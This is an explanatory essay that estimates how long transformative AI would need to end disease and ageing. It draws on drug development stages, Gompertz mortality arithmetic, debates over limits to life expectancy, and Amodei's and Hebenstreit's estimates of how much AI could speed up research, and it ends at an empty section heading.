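# How long it would take to end age-related and genetic disease after a transformative AI breakthrough

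## What is being forecast, and the steps from an idea to a treated population

Transformative AI means artificial intelligence that does nearly all the intellectual work of research better and faster than the best human experts. People who expect such systems often say medicine has the most to gain, and some predict an end to most diseases, or to ageing itself, within years of the breakthrough. These predictions depend on when transformative AI arrives and on how long medicine would then need before most people stopped dying of disease and old age. A forecaster can study that second interval on its own by assuming that the system exists and that its owners put it to work on medicine, and counting from that day.

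Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, framed the problem in much this way in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He set aside whether and when "powerful AI" would arrive and considered the five to ten years afterwards. His definition of powerful AI includes being smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom quantifies the goal. He supposes that rejuvenation medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, 0.05 to 0.08 percent a year. Most deaths at that age have external causes such as accidents, so a population with that risk would have nearly eliminated death from disease or ageing.

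Bostrom's basic model assumes that death rates fall to this level at the moment of launch. That is a fair simplification in a paper about when to launch, but it leaves out the delay between breakthrough and benefit. Bostrom does expect a delay with AI systems just short of full capability. He says they are unlikely to bring large falls in mortality quickly, because many new treatments must pass through extensive clinical trials and then need more time to reach people worldwide. A more capable system would face the same two obstacles at launch, and the dispute is over how much faster it could get past them.

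Transformative AI would provide an enormous amount of research talent, but treatments would still need trial volunteers, a regulator's consent, a factory and a health budget. Nor would it change how long a tumour takes to grow back. In *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025) expect future AI to speed up research greatly, but note that biomedical research depends on some steps that nobody can speed up.

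### What people die of now

About 61 million people died in 2023, according to the World Health Organization's fact sheet *The top 10 causes of death* (2026). About three quarters of deaths come from noncommunicable diseases, which develop gradually and do not spread from person to person. The shares below come mostly from Our World in Data's *Causes of Death*, which uses separate estimates from the Global Burden of Disease study.

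| Cause of death, 2023 | Share of all deaths | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Heart diseases, including stroke | 32% | Our World in Data |
| Cancers | 18% | Our World in Data |
| Infectious diseases | about 14% | Our World in Data |
| Alzheimer's disease and other dementias | about 3.4% (2.1 million deaths) | WHO |
| Accidents | about 4% | Our World in Data |
| Suicide | 1.3% | Our World in Data |
| Murder, war and other violence | under 1% | Our World in Data |

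Within the first row, WHO attributes 16 percent of all deaths to ischaemic heart disease, in which narrowed arteries reduce the heart muscle's blood supply, and about 11 percent to stroke. These figures are uncertain because many poor countries lack a working system of death certificates. Researchers there rely on "verbal autopsies" (interviews with relatives about the final illness) and statistical models.

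Accidents, suicide and violence cause roughly 6 percent of deaths. The other 94 percent, about 57 million a year, are natural deaths. At that rate, more than half a billion more people would die if cures took twenty years instead of ten.

Most of these deaths come from age-related diseases, whose death rates climb steeply as people get older. In French records from 1999, charted by Our World in Data, the death rate from respiratory diseases was 24 times as high at ages 40 to 44 as at ages 20 to 24, and almost 440 times as high at ages 60 to 64. Deaths from accidents and violence rise much more slowly with age.

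Ageing itself is the gradual loss of the body's ability to maintain and repair itself, which raises the risk of many diseases at once. The table has no row for it. As Our World in Data's *Causes of death globally* (2021) points out, even when someone is said to have died of old age, a specific cause stopped the body from functioning. Statisticians also assign each death to one cause, although many old people have several diseases when they die. A patient cured of cancer at 85 may also have a failing heart. Researchers therefore pursue two strategies, one that treats diseases singly and one that tries to slow or reverse the ageing that contributes to them.

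Genetic disease here means disease caused by a fault in the DNA a person is born with. Sickle cell disease and cystic fibrosis are examples, and there are thousands more, most very rare. Some kill in infancy, while Huntington's disease usually appears in middle age. Researchers often know the exact fault responsible, which is rarely true of Alzheimer's disease. But each one may have only a few patients, and the fault may have done its damage before anyone diagnoses the disease. Genetic and age-related diseases overlap somewhat. Inherited variants raise the risk of common heart disease and some cancers, but most cancers grow from DNA damage that cells pick up during life, so they belong with the diseases of age.

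### From an idea to a prescription

Suppose a research team wants a drug to keep arteries from clogging. It begins by looking for a target, a molecule in the body (usually a protein) whose activity drives the disease. If the team picks the wrong target, the drug may work exactly as designed and still leave patients no better off. The team also has to choose this disease over others. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates drugs for the European Union, can publicise diseases that need new medicines but cannot compel a company to work on them, according to its *From lab to patient timeline*.

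Chemists then search for a candidate molecule that acts on the target, reaches the right tissue, leaves other tissues alone and is practical to manufacture. Next, the team tests the candidate in the laboratory and in animals. *The Drug Development Process*, from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), describes these tests as a way to answer basic questions about safety before any person takes the drug. To begin human trials in the United States, the developer sends the FDA the animal results, manufacturing details, trial plans and any earlier human data.

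Human trials usually come in three phases, and FDA's *Step 3* describes what each is for:

- Phase 1 tests safety and dose. Between 20 and 100 people, often healthy volunteers, take the drug while researchers watch how much the body tolerates and what side effects appear. For cancer drugs the participants are patients with that cancer.
- Phase 2 looks for signs of benefit in up to several hundred people who have the disease, and collects more data on side effects. By the FDA's account these trials are too small to show whether the drug will help.
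- Phase 3 tests whether the drug really benefits a particular group of patients. It typically involves 300 to 3,000 people, enough to reveal some of the rarer side effects that smaller trials miss. Researchers compare the drug with an existing treatment, with a placebo (a dummy treatment), or with both.

For the artery drug, the phase 3 researchers would count heart attacks in the treated group and the comparison group. They cannot tell whether the rates differ until enough patients have had one, and analyzing the data faster does not make the heart attacks happen sooner.

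If the results are good, the developer asks a regulator for permission to sell the drug. The regulator, rather than the developer, then judges whether the benefits outweigh the risks. At the European Medicines Agency (EMA), two members of an expert committee, from different countries, lead separate scientific assessments, and the full committee then votes. The committee can object to the trials, the size of the benefit, the side effects or the way the company makes the drug. EMA sends its recommendation to the European Commission, which makes the legally binding decision.

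At about this point, manufacturing has to grow from batches for a few thousand volunteers to a steady supply for everyone who needs the drug, and every dose has to match the one tested in the trials. This is fairly routine for a pill but much harder for treatments made from a patient's own cells.

Someone must also pay for the treatment. In the EU, national and regional authorities negotiate prices and decide what public insurance covers, and EMA has no part in this. EFPIA (2025), the trade association of the European drug industry, lists possible reasons why an approved medicine arrives late or never, such as disagreements over evidence and price, budgets too small to carry out a decision, a lack of diagnosis and supporting facilities, and further layers of regional approval. This is one party's account, since EFPIA represents the companies that ask for the prices, but a missing budget or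 diagnostic test would delay a drug no matter who was at fault.

Finally, a doctor prescribes the drug and the patient agrees to take it. Together they judge its benefits and risks for that patient, whereas the regulator judged them for a whole group. A prescription also requires the patient to have seen a doctor and received a diagnosis. A treatment for ageing would pose an unusual difficulty, because it might work best in people who feel well and have no reason to visit a clinic. Regulators keep monitoring for harm after sales begin, and can act if a drug proves less safe or less effective than the trials suggested.

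### Three milestones that claims run together

People who say that AI will "cure" a disease seldom say which event on this path they mean. They could mean at least three. A first working treatment exists once researchers have shown that something works in people, normally in phase 3, though a dramatic effect can be clear earlier. Approval in one country makes the treatment legal to sell there. General use begins when most of the people who could benefit receive it. The discovery lag is the time from the first scientific insight to the first working treatment. The adoption lag is the time from the first working treatment to general use, and it includes regulatory review, manufacture, payment and prescription.

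Recent statements by Amodei show how much depends on this. *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* (Mion, 2026) reported his September 2026 prediction that AI could help cure most diseases within five to ten years. In November, in a video for investors ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing, he went further, saying that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be relics of the past within ten years, according to Park (2026), writing in Korean for iNews24. *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the German politician Karl Lauterbach and several doctors called the timeline for cancer impossible.

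"Help cure most diseases" could describe a world in which treatments for most diseases have succeeded in trials but few patients have received them. A disease is a "relic of the past" only once it has stopped killing people, which requires treatment to be in general use nearly everywhere. Someone could consistently believe the September prediction and reject the November one. Amodei's 2024 essay counted its five to ten years from the arrival of powerful AI, whereas the 2026 statements, as reported, count from the present.

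Death statistics show the gap between having a working treatment and getting it into general use. HIV can be treated with effective drugs, and worldwide deaths from HIV and AIDS fell by 62 percent between 2000 and 2023. Yet WHO still lists the disease among the ten leading causes of death in low-income countries, along with malaria and tuberculosis, which are also treatable. According to Our World in Data, around 1,400 young children die of diarrhoeal diseases every day, although rehydration treatment is cheap and simple. The scientific work on these problems is far from finished, but a large share of the deaths happen because people lack clean water, clinics and money. An AI that only discovered treatments would leave those shortages in place, but one that also made countries richer, or medicines far cheaper to produce and deliver, might reduce them.

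Even in rich countries, approval is a poor indicator of general use. EMA's *Authorisation of medicines* explains that a company may market an EU-authorised medicine throughout the Union, but patients in each country must wait for that country's own decisions on price and payment. Access to the same approved drug can therefore differ greatly between neighbouring countries.

### Learning from past cases

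The natural way to estimate any of these lags is to start with what forecasters call a base rate, which is how often or how fast something happened in comparable past cases. For the artery drug, a forecaster would look up what happened to earlier heart drugs before considering what is special about this one. This guards against the common error of imagining a project going to plan and forgetting the many ways similar projects stalled.

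But no past case had transformative AI behind it. Every drug in the historical record came from human teams that could read only so many papers and pursue only so many ideas. *You are moving out of your reference class* makes this objection about ambitious projects in general, arguing that base rates from before AI are becoming "as obsolete as estimates of travel time from the age of horses." A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster chooses for comparison. The essay also points out that, even without AI, two people can choose different classes and never agree. One forecaster might compare an AI-designed cancer drug with all cancer drugs, another with only the few that had an unusually well understood target, and they would start from very different base rates.

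The objection that a cleverer system would have avoided past delays has force, but if forecasters can use it to dismiss any delay, no record can count against a prediction of rapid cures. The prediction would then rest only on an idea of what intelligence can do. A more careful forecaster would ask what took up the time at each step. Finding a target involves a lot of reading, reasoning and choosing between experiments, so the pace of human teams may be a poor guide to the pace of an AI. Following heart patients until enough of them have had a heart attack is mostly waiting, so the past is a much better guide there, unless regulators agree to accept a quicker measurement, such as a blood test, in place of heart attacks.

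## What life tables say about ending each disease and about ending ageing

Knowing how many years of life each possible advance would add helps to forecast when people will stop dying of disease and ageing. Demographers estimate this with a life table, which applies one year's death rates, age by age, to an imaginary group of 100,000 newborns until all have died. Life expectancy at birth is the group's average age at death. In 2023 it was 76.3 years for women and 71.5 for men worldwide, according to *Global age-sex-specific all-cause mortality and life expectancy estimates for 204 countries*. To estimate the effect of an advance, demographers remove a disease from the table, or stop death rates from rising with age, and recalculate life expectancy. Stopping the rise adds far more years than removing diseases, which adds fewer than most people expect.

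### The Gompertz law

In 1825 the British actuary Benjamin Gompertz observed that adult death rates rise exponentially with age. In modern notation:

h(x) = a·e^(bx)

Here h(x) is the mortality hazard at age x, a sets the overall level of risk, and b sets how fast it rises with age. Adult death rates double about every eight years, so b is about 0.087 (ln 2 divided by 8). American life expectancy reached 79 in 2024, according to Scientific American's *Life expectancy hits all-time high*. A Gompertz curve with that life expectancy gives a risk of death of about 0.4 percent a year at age 50, 2.2 percent at 70 and 5.3 percent at 80. The formula works well for most of adult life, but it leaves out infant deaths and most accidents among the young. Researchers disagree about whether death rates level off after about 105.

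If medicine halved the death rate at every age, the hazard would become (a/2)·e^(bx). Because the hazard doubles every eight years, this is the same as a·e^(b(x − 8)), so a 78-year-old would have the risk that a 70-year-old had before. The risk would still double every eight years, so the halving would add only about eight years to life expectancy.

More generally, dividing all death rates by k adds about ln k / b years. A 90 percent cut adds 27 years and a 99 percent cut adds 53. Amodei has guessed that lifespans could reach 150. Raising life expectancy from 79 to 150 without changing how steeply death rates climb with age would mean dividing them by more than 400.

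### What a cure for one disease would add

The same formula gives a rough value for each cure. Cancers cause 18 percent of deaths worldwide. If that share were the same at every age, a complete cure would multiply death rates by 0.82.

| Change in death rates at every age | Years added to life expectancy |
|---|---|
| Dementia removed (3.4% of deaths) | 0.4 |
| Cancer removed (18%) | 2.3 |
| Heart disease and stroke removed (32%) | 4.5 |
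| Cancer, heart disease and stroke removed (50%) | 8 |
| Three quarters of all deaths removed | 16 |

Published estimates based on full life tables are similar. For the best known, published in *Science* in 1990, the public health researcher S. Jay Olshansky and two colleagues used American death rates from the 1980s. They found that eliminating all cancer would add about three years to life expectancy, and that eliminating all circulatory disease, diabetes and cancer together would add about 15 or 16. The real figure for cancer is higher than the table's partly because cancer kills many people in their fifties and sixties, who lose more years of life than people who die older.

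The gains are small because of competing causes of death. A woman whose cancer is cured at 75 still has the heart, lungs and brain of a 75-year-old, and the risk from each keeps rising. Olshansky compares this to Whac-a-Mole, a game in which players hit toy moles that pop up from holes. In his comparison, the longer people live, the more moles appear and the faster they come.

Demographers usually assume that someone saved from one disease faces the average risk from all the others. Their estimates of the life expectancy gained are too high if people saved from cancer are frailer than average, and too low if the same treatment protects against several diseases, as lowering blood pressure protects against both heart attacks and strokes. Neither correction is likely to raise an estimated gain of three years to thirty.

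Life expectancy also understates the benefit of some cures. Ending dementia would add only about five months to the average life, but it would spare millions of people years of decline. Inherited diseases that kill children barely affect the average because they are rare, but a child cured of one might gain seventy years.

Giving everyone what high-income countries already have would raise life expectancy more than curing cancer would. In the global estimates, women in high-income countries live to 83.7 on average and men to 78.5, about seven years longer than the world average for each sex. Some of that gap comes from clean water, diet and safety rather than medicine. Bringing everyone up to the high-income level would add nearly as many years as halving death rates at every age.

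### Has life expectancy reached a ceiling?

For most of the 20th century, life expectancy in rich countries rose by about three years a decade. Olshansky argued in 1990 that this could not last, and that average life expectancy was unlikely to exceed 85. In 2024 he and three colleagues re-examined the question using three decades of new data.

Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit* describes a study of death rates from 1990 to 2019 in Japan, South Korea, Australia, France, Italy, Switzerland, Sweden, Spain, Hong Kong and the United States. Gains in life expectancy slowed everywhere except South Korea and Hong Kong, perhaps because their big improvements came late, and American life expectancy fell. Even in Hong Kong, the longest-lived of these populations, the researchers expected only 12.8 percent of girls and 4.4 percent of boys born in 2019 to reach 100.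 They also calculated that about 6 percent of Japanese women would live to 150 if the old pace had continued, a result Olshansky said he hoped readers would see for themselves was ridiculous.

The team also calculated that raising men's life expectancy from 82 to 83 would take a 9.5 percent cut in death rates at every age, and raising women's from 88 to 89 would take a 20.3 percent cut, according to Healio's *Advances in life expectancy have slowed with major gains implausible* (2024). The men's figure is close to the 8.3 percent that the Gompertz formula gives if death rates double every eight years of age. The women's figure is hard to reconcile with the formula, because even with a six-year doubling time, one extra year would take only an 11 percent cut. It would therefore be unwise to treat 20 percent per added year as a general rule.

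Other researchers have confirmed the slowdown with a different method. Most life expectancy figures are "period" figures, which combine the death rates of all ages in a single year. A "cohort" figure follows people born in the same year, and requires a forecast of future death rates for those still alive. *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) uses six methods to make such forecasts for 23 rich countries. In the best-performing countries, life expectancy rose by 0.46 years with each birth year from 1900 to 1938. The forecasts give a rise of 0.22 to 0.29 years for each birth year from 1939 to 2000. At the earlier pace, people born in 1980 would live to 100 on average, but the forecasts put the average below 100 for every birth year up to 2000.

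Because forecasts like these have been too pessimistic before, Andrade and colleagues tested their methods on people born between 1919 and 1938, whose deaths were already known. Several methods underestimated how long these people lived. In the best-performing countries, errors of that size would explain between 13 and 79 percent of the gap between the forecasts and the old trend. The size of the slowdown is therefore quite uncertain, though its main cause is not. In Switzerland, more than half of the slowdown comes from children under five, whose death rates are now so low that little remains to be gained. Saving a baby adds about eighty years of life, while saving an 85-year-old adds only a few, so the same medical effort now adds less to life expectancy. Doubling the forecast rate of improvement would raise the Swiss gain from 0.20 to 0.32 years per birth year, still well short of the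 historical 0.52.

Some of the slowdown looks avoidable. Life expectancy rose more slowly after 2011 in every country covered by *Changing life expectancy in European countries 1990–2021* except Norway. A biological limit should have slowed the rise in Norway too. In many of the other countries, progress against heart disease and cancer weakened while body weights kept rising.

Optimists reply that researchers should not look for a limit in national averages. *Human life expectancies are still rising* finds that the highest life expectancy of any population each year has risen in a straight line since 1840, including over the last two decades. Results for 450 regions of Western Europe, in *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, fall between the two positions. Men's life expectancy rose by about 100 days a year until the mid-2000s and more slowly after that,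 but the leading regions continued to advance. The demographers Dmitri Jdanov and Domantas Jasilionis accept that further progress will be difficult but warn against ignoring optimistic scenarios, according to the Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research's *The Debate on the Limits of Human Life Extension Continues* (2024).

William Mair, a biologist who studies ageing, made the most important reply for a forecast that assumes transformative AI. In Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits* (2024), he agreed that medicine had not slowed human ageing between 1990 and 2019, but pointed out that nobody had deployed anything meant to slow it. The data therefore cannot show whether such a treatment would work. The evolutionary biologist Michael Rose told Salon's *Age limit* (2024) that some animals with the same basic cell biology as humans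 do not age at all. This suggests that no law of nature makes ageing unavoidable, but it does not show how hard ageing would be to stop in humans.

Olshansky's team calls radical life extension implausible this century "until it becomes possible to modulate the biological rate of aging." Their result is good evidence about a future in which doctors keep treating diseases one at a time, but weak evidence about the future AI optimists expect, in which there are working treatments for ageing.

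### Holding risk at its level at age 20

In Bostrom's scenario, everyone keeps the risk of death of a healthy 20-year-old. In the Gompertz formula this means setting b to zero, whereas curing diseases one by one mostly lowers a. When the annual risk is constant, life expectancy in years is one divided by that risk, just as someone rolling a die waits six rolls on average for a six. Bostrom uses a risk of 0.07 percent a year, which gives 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years. Half the population would still be alive after roughly 990 years.

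The figure of 1,400 years is too uncertain to use as a forecast. It varies from 1,250 to 2,000 years within Bostrom's own range for the risk at age 20, and it assumes that accidents and violence stay at today's level for over a millennium. Bostrom told a reader that he had picked the number "somewhat arbitrarily" to illustrate a point.

Bostrom's point concerned how much danger from AI would be worth accepting. Suppose people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. Launching it would then raise life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 percent. Bostrom also considers a case where AI adds only 20 years, perhaps because ageing remains untreated, and the threshold falls to 33 percent. Those 20 years are still more than the 15 or 16 gained by curing all circulatory diseases, diabetes and cancer.

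In his calculation, everyone faces a death rate of 1 in 40 a year before launch, and a successful launch immediately cuts it to 1 in 1,400. He does not explain why the new treatments would escape the delays he expects for medicine from weaker AI. His later models add pauses, safety tests and changes in the death rate before launch, but the lower rate still applies from launch day. In a footnote, he concedes that launch may be gradual and says the main considerations should still apply.

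The replies to Bostrom do not fill this gap. One reader of his post listed the slow spread of therapies among the reasons many people might gain nothing. Bostrom told another reader that longevity medicine would struggle to have a global effect if treatments were expensive, though he was discussing medicine developed before superintelligence. The mathematician Olle Häggström attacked the paper for ignoring consent and future generations. But in *Full speed ahead!* he granted that the prospects for radical life extension "do look excellent" if the AI is safe, and did not ask how long achieving it would take.

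It is easy to add a delay of D years to the model. If m₀ is the old death rate and m₁ the new one, the average person alive at launch can expect this many more years:

(1 − e^(−m₀D))/m₀ + e^(−m₀D)/m₁

The figure is 1,400 with no delay, about 1,100 with a ten-year delay and about 865 with a twenty-year delay. The twenty-year delay lowers Bostrom's threshold only from 97 to 95 percent, so his simplification weakens his argument about whether to launch only slightly. It is much more misleading if readers use the model to predict who will benefit.

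### Who would live through a delay

Bostrom gives a rate of 170,000 deaths a day. At that rate, a twenty-year delay would mean about 1.2 billion deaths, equal to roughly 15 percent of the people now alive. Under his constant death rate of 1 in 40 per year, 39 percent of them would die in that time. The constant rate gives the right average remaining lifespan but the wrong timing, because under it young people die too soon and old people too late.

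The Gompertz curve corrects this. The table uses the version that matches American life expectancy in 2024 for men and women combined, with death rates assumed to stay the same until the new treatments arrive.

| Age when transformative AI arrives | Alive 10 years later | Alive 20 years later | Alive 30 years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 94% | 81% | 57% |
| 70 | 70% | 30% | 4% |
| 80 | 43% | 6% | under 0.1% |

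These figures are approximate. Real death rates after 90 are somewhat above the curve, so the chances shown for reaching 100 are probably a little too high. People in good health have better odds than the table shows, and people in poorer countries mostly have worse ones.

If the treatments take twenty years to arrive instead of ten, a 50-year-old's chance of living to see them falls from 94 to 81 percent, and a 70-year-old's falls from 70 to 30 percent. Most 80-year-olds would die within ten years. Two forecasts that differ by a decade may therefore imply similar chances for today's children but very different chances for their grandparents.

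Partial progress during the wait would greatly improve people's chances of living to receive better treatments. Halving someone's death rate would add only eight years to their life expectancy, but it would turn their chance of surviving any given period into its square root. If early treatments halved death rates at the start, a 70-year-old's chance of living another twenty years would rise from 30 to 55 percent, and an 80-year-old's chance of living another ten would rise from 43 to 65 percent.

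### Longevity escape velocity

Longevity escape velocity is the point at which medicine improves so fast that people's remaining life expectancy stops shrinking as they get older. A common shorthand is that life expectancy rises by at least one year every year. On this view, people don't need a complete cure for ageing at the outset, as long as each treatment keeps them alive until the next one.

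The gerontologist Aubrey de Grey made an early case for taking the prospect of much longer lives seriously in *Escape Velocity* (2004). It opens with a radio debate in which the biologist David Sinclair said medicine could extend human life only modestly, by perhaps 30 percent. The bioethicist Leon Kass, who worried about extreme life extension, answered that modest success in science often leads to advances far beyond what anyone expected. De Grey agreed with Kass on that point. The argument gives a reason to expect progress to continue after a first success, but it doesn't show how fast.

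The Gompertz formula gives the speed required. Each birthday raises a person's risk of death by about 9 percent. Suppose new treatments lower death rates at every age at a rate c, so that after t years the rates are e^(−ct) times what they were. A person whose risk starts at h₀ then has a risk of:

h₀·e^((b − c)t)

If c is smaller than b, the risk still rises with age, but more slowly. If the two are equal, improvement cancels ageing and the risk stays constant. This requires death rates at every age to fall by 8.3 percent a year. If c is larger than b, the risk falls as people get older, at least until accidents and violence are the main dangers left.

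Reaching this speed would hold each person's risk of death at the level it had already reached, so older people would still have fewer years ahead of them than younger people. A 50-year-old whose risk stopped rising could expect about 250 more years, compared with 31 at today's death rates. A 70-year-old could expect 45 instead of 15, and an 80-year-old 19 instead of 9. The oldest people would need rejuvenation, meaning treatment that returns their risk to that of someone much younger, to expect anything like Bostrom's 1,400 years.

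The fastest sustained rise in life expectancy in the 20th century was three years per decade, which corresponds to death rates falling by about 2.6 percent a year. To reach escape velocity, death rates would have to fall more than three times as fast. Much of the historical gain came from saving children, which rich countries cannot repeat. The yearly declines would also have to compound, cutting death rates by 58 percent in ten years and by 93 percent in thirty.

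Cures for individual diseases could supply some of this, but not indefinitely. Eliminating all circulatory diseases, diabetes and cancer would add about 16 years to life expectancy, so if the cures came into general use over 16 years, they would only just keep pace with ageing. After that, few large diseases would be left to cure, and a person's risk of dying would again rise with each birthday unless treatments for ageing itself were ready.

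## Arguments about how far intelligence can speed up medical research

To reach longevity escape velocity, medicine would have to lower death rates more than three times as fast as it did at its fastest in the 20th century. Amodei expects transformative AI to speed up progress in biology about tenfold, which would probably be enough. Several critics who also expect AI to be very useful think the speedup would be much smaller, because experiments, trials and institutions would still limit the pace.

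### The case for a tenfold speed-up

The powerful AI in Amodei's essay can work alone on a task for days or weeks, use a computer as a remote employee would, order materials, and direct laboratory robots or human technicians. Its owners can run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed, on separate problems or on the same one. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

He doubts that such a country would transform the world within days. He also rejects the opposite view, that it would add very little because a lack of data and the slowness of society already hold science back. To find a position in between, he borrows an idea from economics. An air force that is short of planes gains little by hiring more pilots, and a laboratory that is short of something other than intelligence would gain little from more intelligence. He lists five factors that could hold progress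 back:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- **Data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them. A superintelligent physicist might help mainly by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.
- **Complexity.** In a chaotic system, tiny errors grow until prediction fails, so even a far better mind could see only slightly further ahead.
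- **Human constraints.** These include laws, the rules for clinical trials, people's habits and the behaviour of governments.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, for example.

He thinks the first three matter most in biology, and that human constraints become important later, in clinical trials. He expects every constraint except physical law to loosen over time, as AI invents new tools and finds ways around the obstacles.

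His optimism rests on his estimate that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology. Most of these discoveries are general tools for measuring or changing living things. His examples include genome sequencing, the gene-editing method CRISPR, and CAR-T therapy, in which doctors reprogram a patient's immune cells to attack a cancer. He thinks that more and better researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could have been made years earlier, and many came from small projects that few people took seriously, so a lack of money does not explain why they took so long. Most also do not depend on one another, so AI researchers could pursue hundreds at once.

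This evidence is weaker than it looks. Scientists who have made one great discovery get better laboratories and students, which would help them make a second even without unusual skill. Amodei's main example of a discovery that came later than it could have is CRISPR, part of a bacterial immune system. He says biologists knew of it for 25 years before anyone thought of using it to edit genes. Researchers noticed the repeated DNA sequences in 1987, but they worked out the link to immunity only in the mid-2000s, when databases held enough viral DNA for them to spot a match. A cleverer biologist in 1990 would probably have lacked the data to find this link. The gene editor came only about five years after experiments confirmed the immune function in 2007.

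It is also uncertain how much overall progress would speed up if major discoveries came more often. If major discoveries supply half of all progress and start to come ten times as often, while the other half continues at its old rate, biology would move 5.5 times as fast. A century of progress would then take about 18 years. Amodei expects 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years because he thinks the rest of biology and medicine mostly follows from the big discoveries.

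He is very sceptical that AI could fit 100 years of biological progress into one, because too many animal experiments and new instruments would have to work the first time. Each round of building and testing takes a minimum amount of time, and some lessons take several rounds however clever the researcher is. But many projects can run in parallel, so he is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He allows about a year to develop a single drug from start to finish, partly because treatments that work very well are easier to test.

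His predictions for the 5 to 10 years after powerful AI arrives are specific:

| Area | What Amodei expects | His reservations |
|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | Reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infections | Poverty may prevent eradication; fast-evolving germs may persist |
| Cancer | Deaths and new cases down by 95% or more | Some rare, difficult cancers may remain |
| Genetic disease | Embryo screening prevents most cases; a successor to CRISPR cures most living patients | Diseases that affect cells throughout the body may be the last to go |
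| Alzheimer's disease | Prevention, perhaps by fairly simple means | Existing damage may be very hard to reverse |
| Heart disease, diabetes and most others | Much better treatment | He thinks most are easier than cancer |
| Mental illness | Cures for most conditions | Differences in brain structure may be harder to treat |
| Ageing | Lifespan doubles to about 150 years | Nobody may know within the ten years that this has happened |

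Amodei says he used no rigorous method to draw up this list, and the cancer figure shows how loose it is. He notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2 percent a year. At that pace, they would fall by 64 percent over the next 50 years and 87 percent over the next 100. A 95 percent cut would take almost 150 years, longer than the century of progress he expects AI to compress.

### How a short wait comes to dominate

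Hebenstreit and colleagues express the idea of a minimum delay in a formula:

Total time = compressible time / acceleration factor + non-compressible time

Non-compressible time is the part of a project that more intelligence cannot shorten, such as waiting for cells to grow. Computer scientists use a similar idea, Amdahl's law, to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it is sped up.

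Their example is a three-year project, about the length of a doctorate. It contains 24 months of mental work, such as planning, analysis and writing, and 12 months of laboratory work, of which 3 are biological waiting. They estimate that current AI could double the speed of everything except the waiting, which would cut the project to 19.5 months. For future AI they assume that mental work goes 100 times as fast and laboratory work 25 times as fast:

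24/100 + 9/25 + 3 = 3.6 months

The project now takes a tenth of the time. The 3 months of waiting make up 83 percent of the total, up from 8 percent, so even infinitely fast thinking and laboratory work would save only another 18 days. If only the thinking sped up and the laboratory work stayed at human speed, the project would take just over a year.

The result matches Amodei's tenfold estimate, but this is a coincidence. It depends almost entirely on the 3 months of waiting, which the researchers chose for illustration. Keeping everything else in their example the same, other choices give very different answers:

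| Waiting time in the 36-month project | Duration with future AI | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.7 months | 21 times |
| 3 months | 3.6 months | 10 times |
| 6 months | 6.5 months | 5.6 times |
| 12 months | 12.2 months | 2.9 times |

The factors of 100 and 25 are uncertain too. Hebenstreit and colleagues based them on the higher speed-ups in 16 publications, most of which measured single tasks. One AI system wrote encyclopaedia-style articles in 8 minutes each, compared with the 10 to 40 hours that human editors report. An automated chemistry workflow ran 688 experiments in 8 days, about 40 times as fast as people would have, by handling 16 samples in parallel. Parallel work produces more results but doesn't speed up individual reactions, so it helps less when each experiment depends on the last. Whole projects gained less. One protein-engineering project that used AI took six months,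 including shipping delays, instead of the usual 6 to 12.

Hebenstreit and colleagues also asked eight experienced biomedical researchers to judge these factors against a project each had led. The projects lasted six years on average, and mental work took up 73 percent of the time. All seven who rated experiment design thought a hundredfold speed-up was an overestimate. Seven of the eight said the same about generating hypotheses, and seven thought 25-fold was too high for carrying out experiments. About half found a hundredfold speed-up plausible for ethics approval and for writing papers. All eight thought the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools would limit progress, and six called it a major or crucial limit.

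Eight people are a small sample. This forecast assumes that AI can generate hypotheses, so doubts about that matter less than doubts about carrying out experiments. One researcher pointed out that taking blood from 200 people takes a certain amount of time. Another had studied an effect three months after treatment, and that wait would have been the same whoever ran the study.

Some delays in medical research are administrative. In one study that Hebenstreit and colleagues cite, peer review of a paper took 17 weeks, although reviewers spend only about six hours on each round. Ethics approval takes 50 to 138 days on average. Their model counts both as mental work that AI could do 100 times as fast. That is reasonable if AI does the reviewing, but far too optimistic if institutions keep their human committees and monthly meetings.

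### A field with almost no waiting

Mathematics is a useful comparison because its researchers have almost no experiments to wait for. In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, Duraisamy (2025) guessed that deep thinking and routine mathematical labour make up perhaps 90 percent of the bottleneck in pure mathematics. He thought AI could plausibly fit a decade of progress into a year. That tenfold speedup is also the maximum possible if the other 10 percent of the work stays at its old speed, though he warned that very capable AI might change the proportions.

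Duraisamy cites AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, as an early indicator. It solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Some proofs can be checked in milliseconds, so an AI system can learn from a huge number of failed attempts without waiting for laboratory results.

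Some medical problems may resemble mathematical ones in that reasoning from what is already known could solve them. For example, someone might find a good drug target by connecting two published findings. But the role of a particular protein in Alzheimer's disease is a fact about brains, and reasoning alone may not establish it if nobody has made the right measurement. Mistakes also do much less harm in mathematics. An AI can try and discard a thousand false proofs without hurting anyone, while testing a thousand bad drugs would use up cells, animals and eventually patients before researchers had ruled them all out.

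The comparison therefore works best for the early steps, such as choosing a target and designing a molecule. If AI made those steps almost instant, testing would take up nearly all the remaining time.

### Why better drugs may still face slow trials

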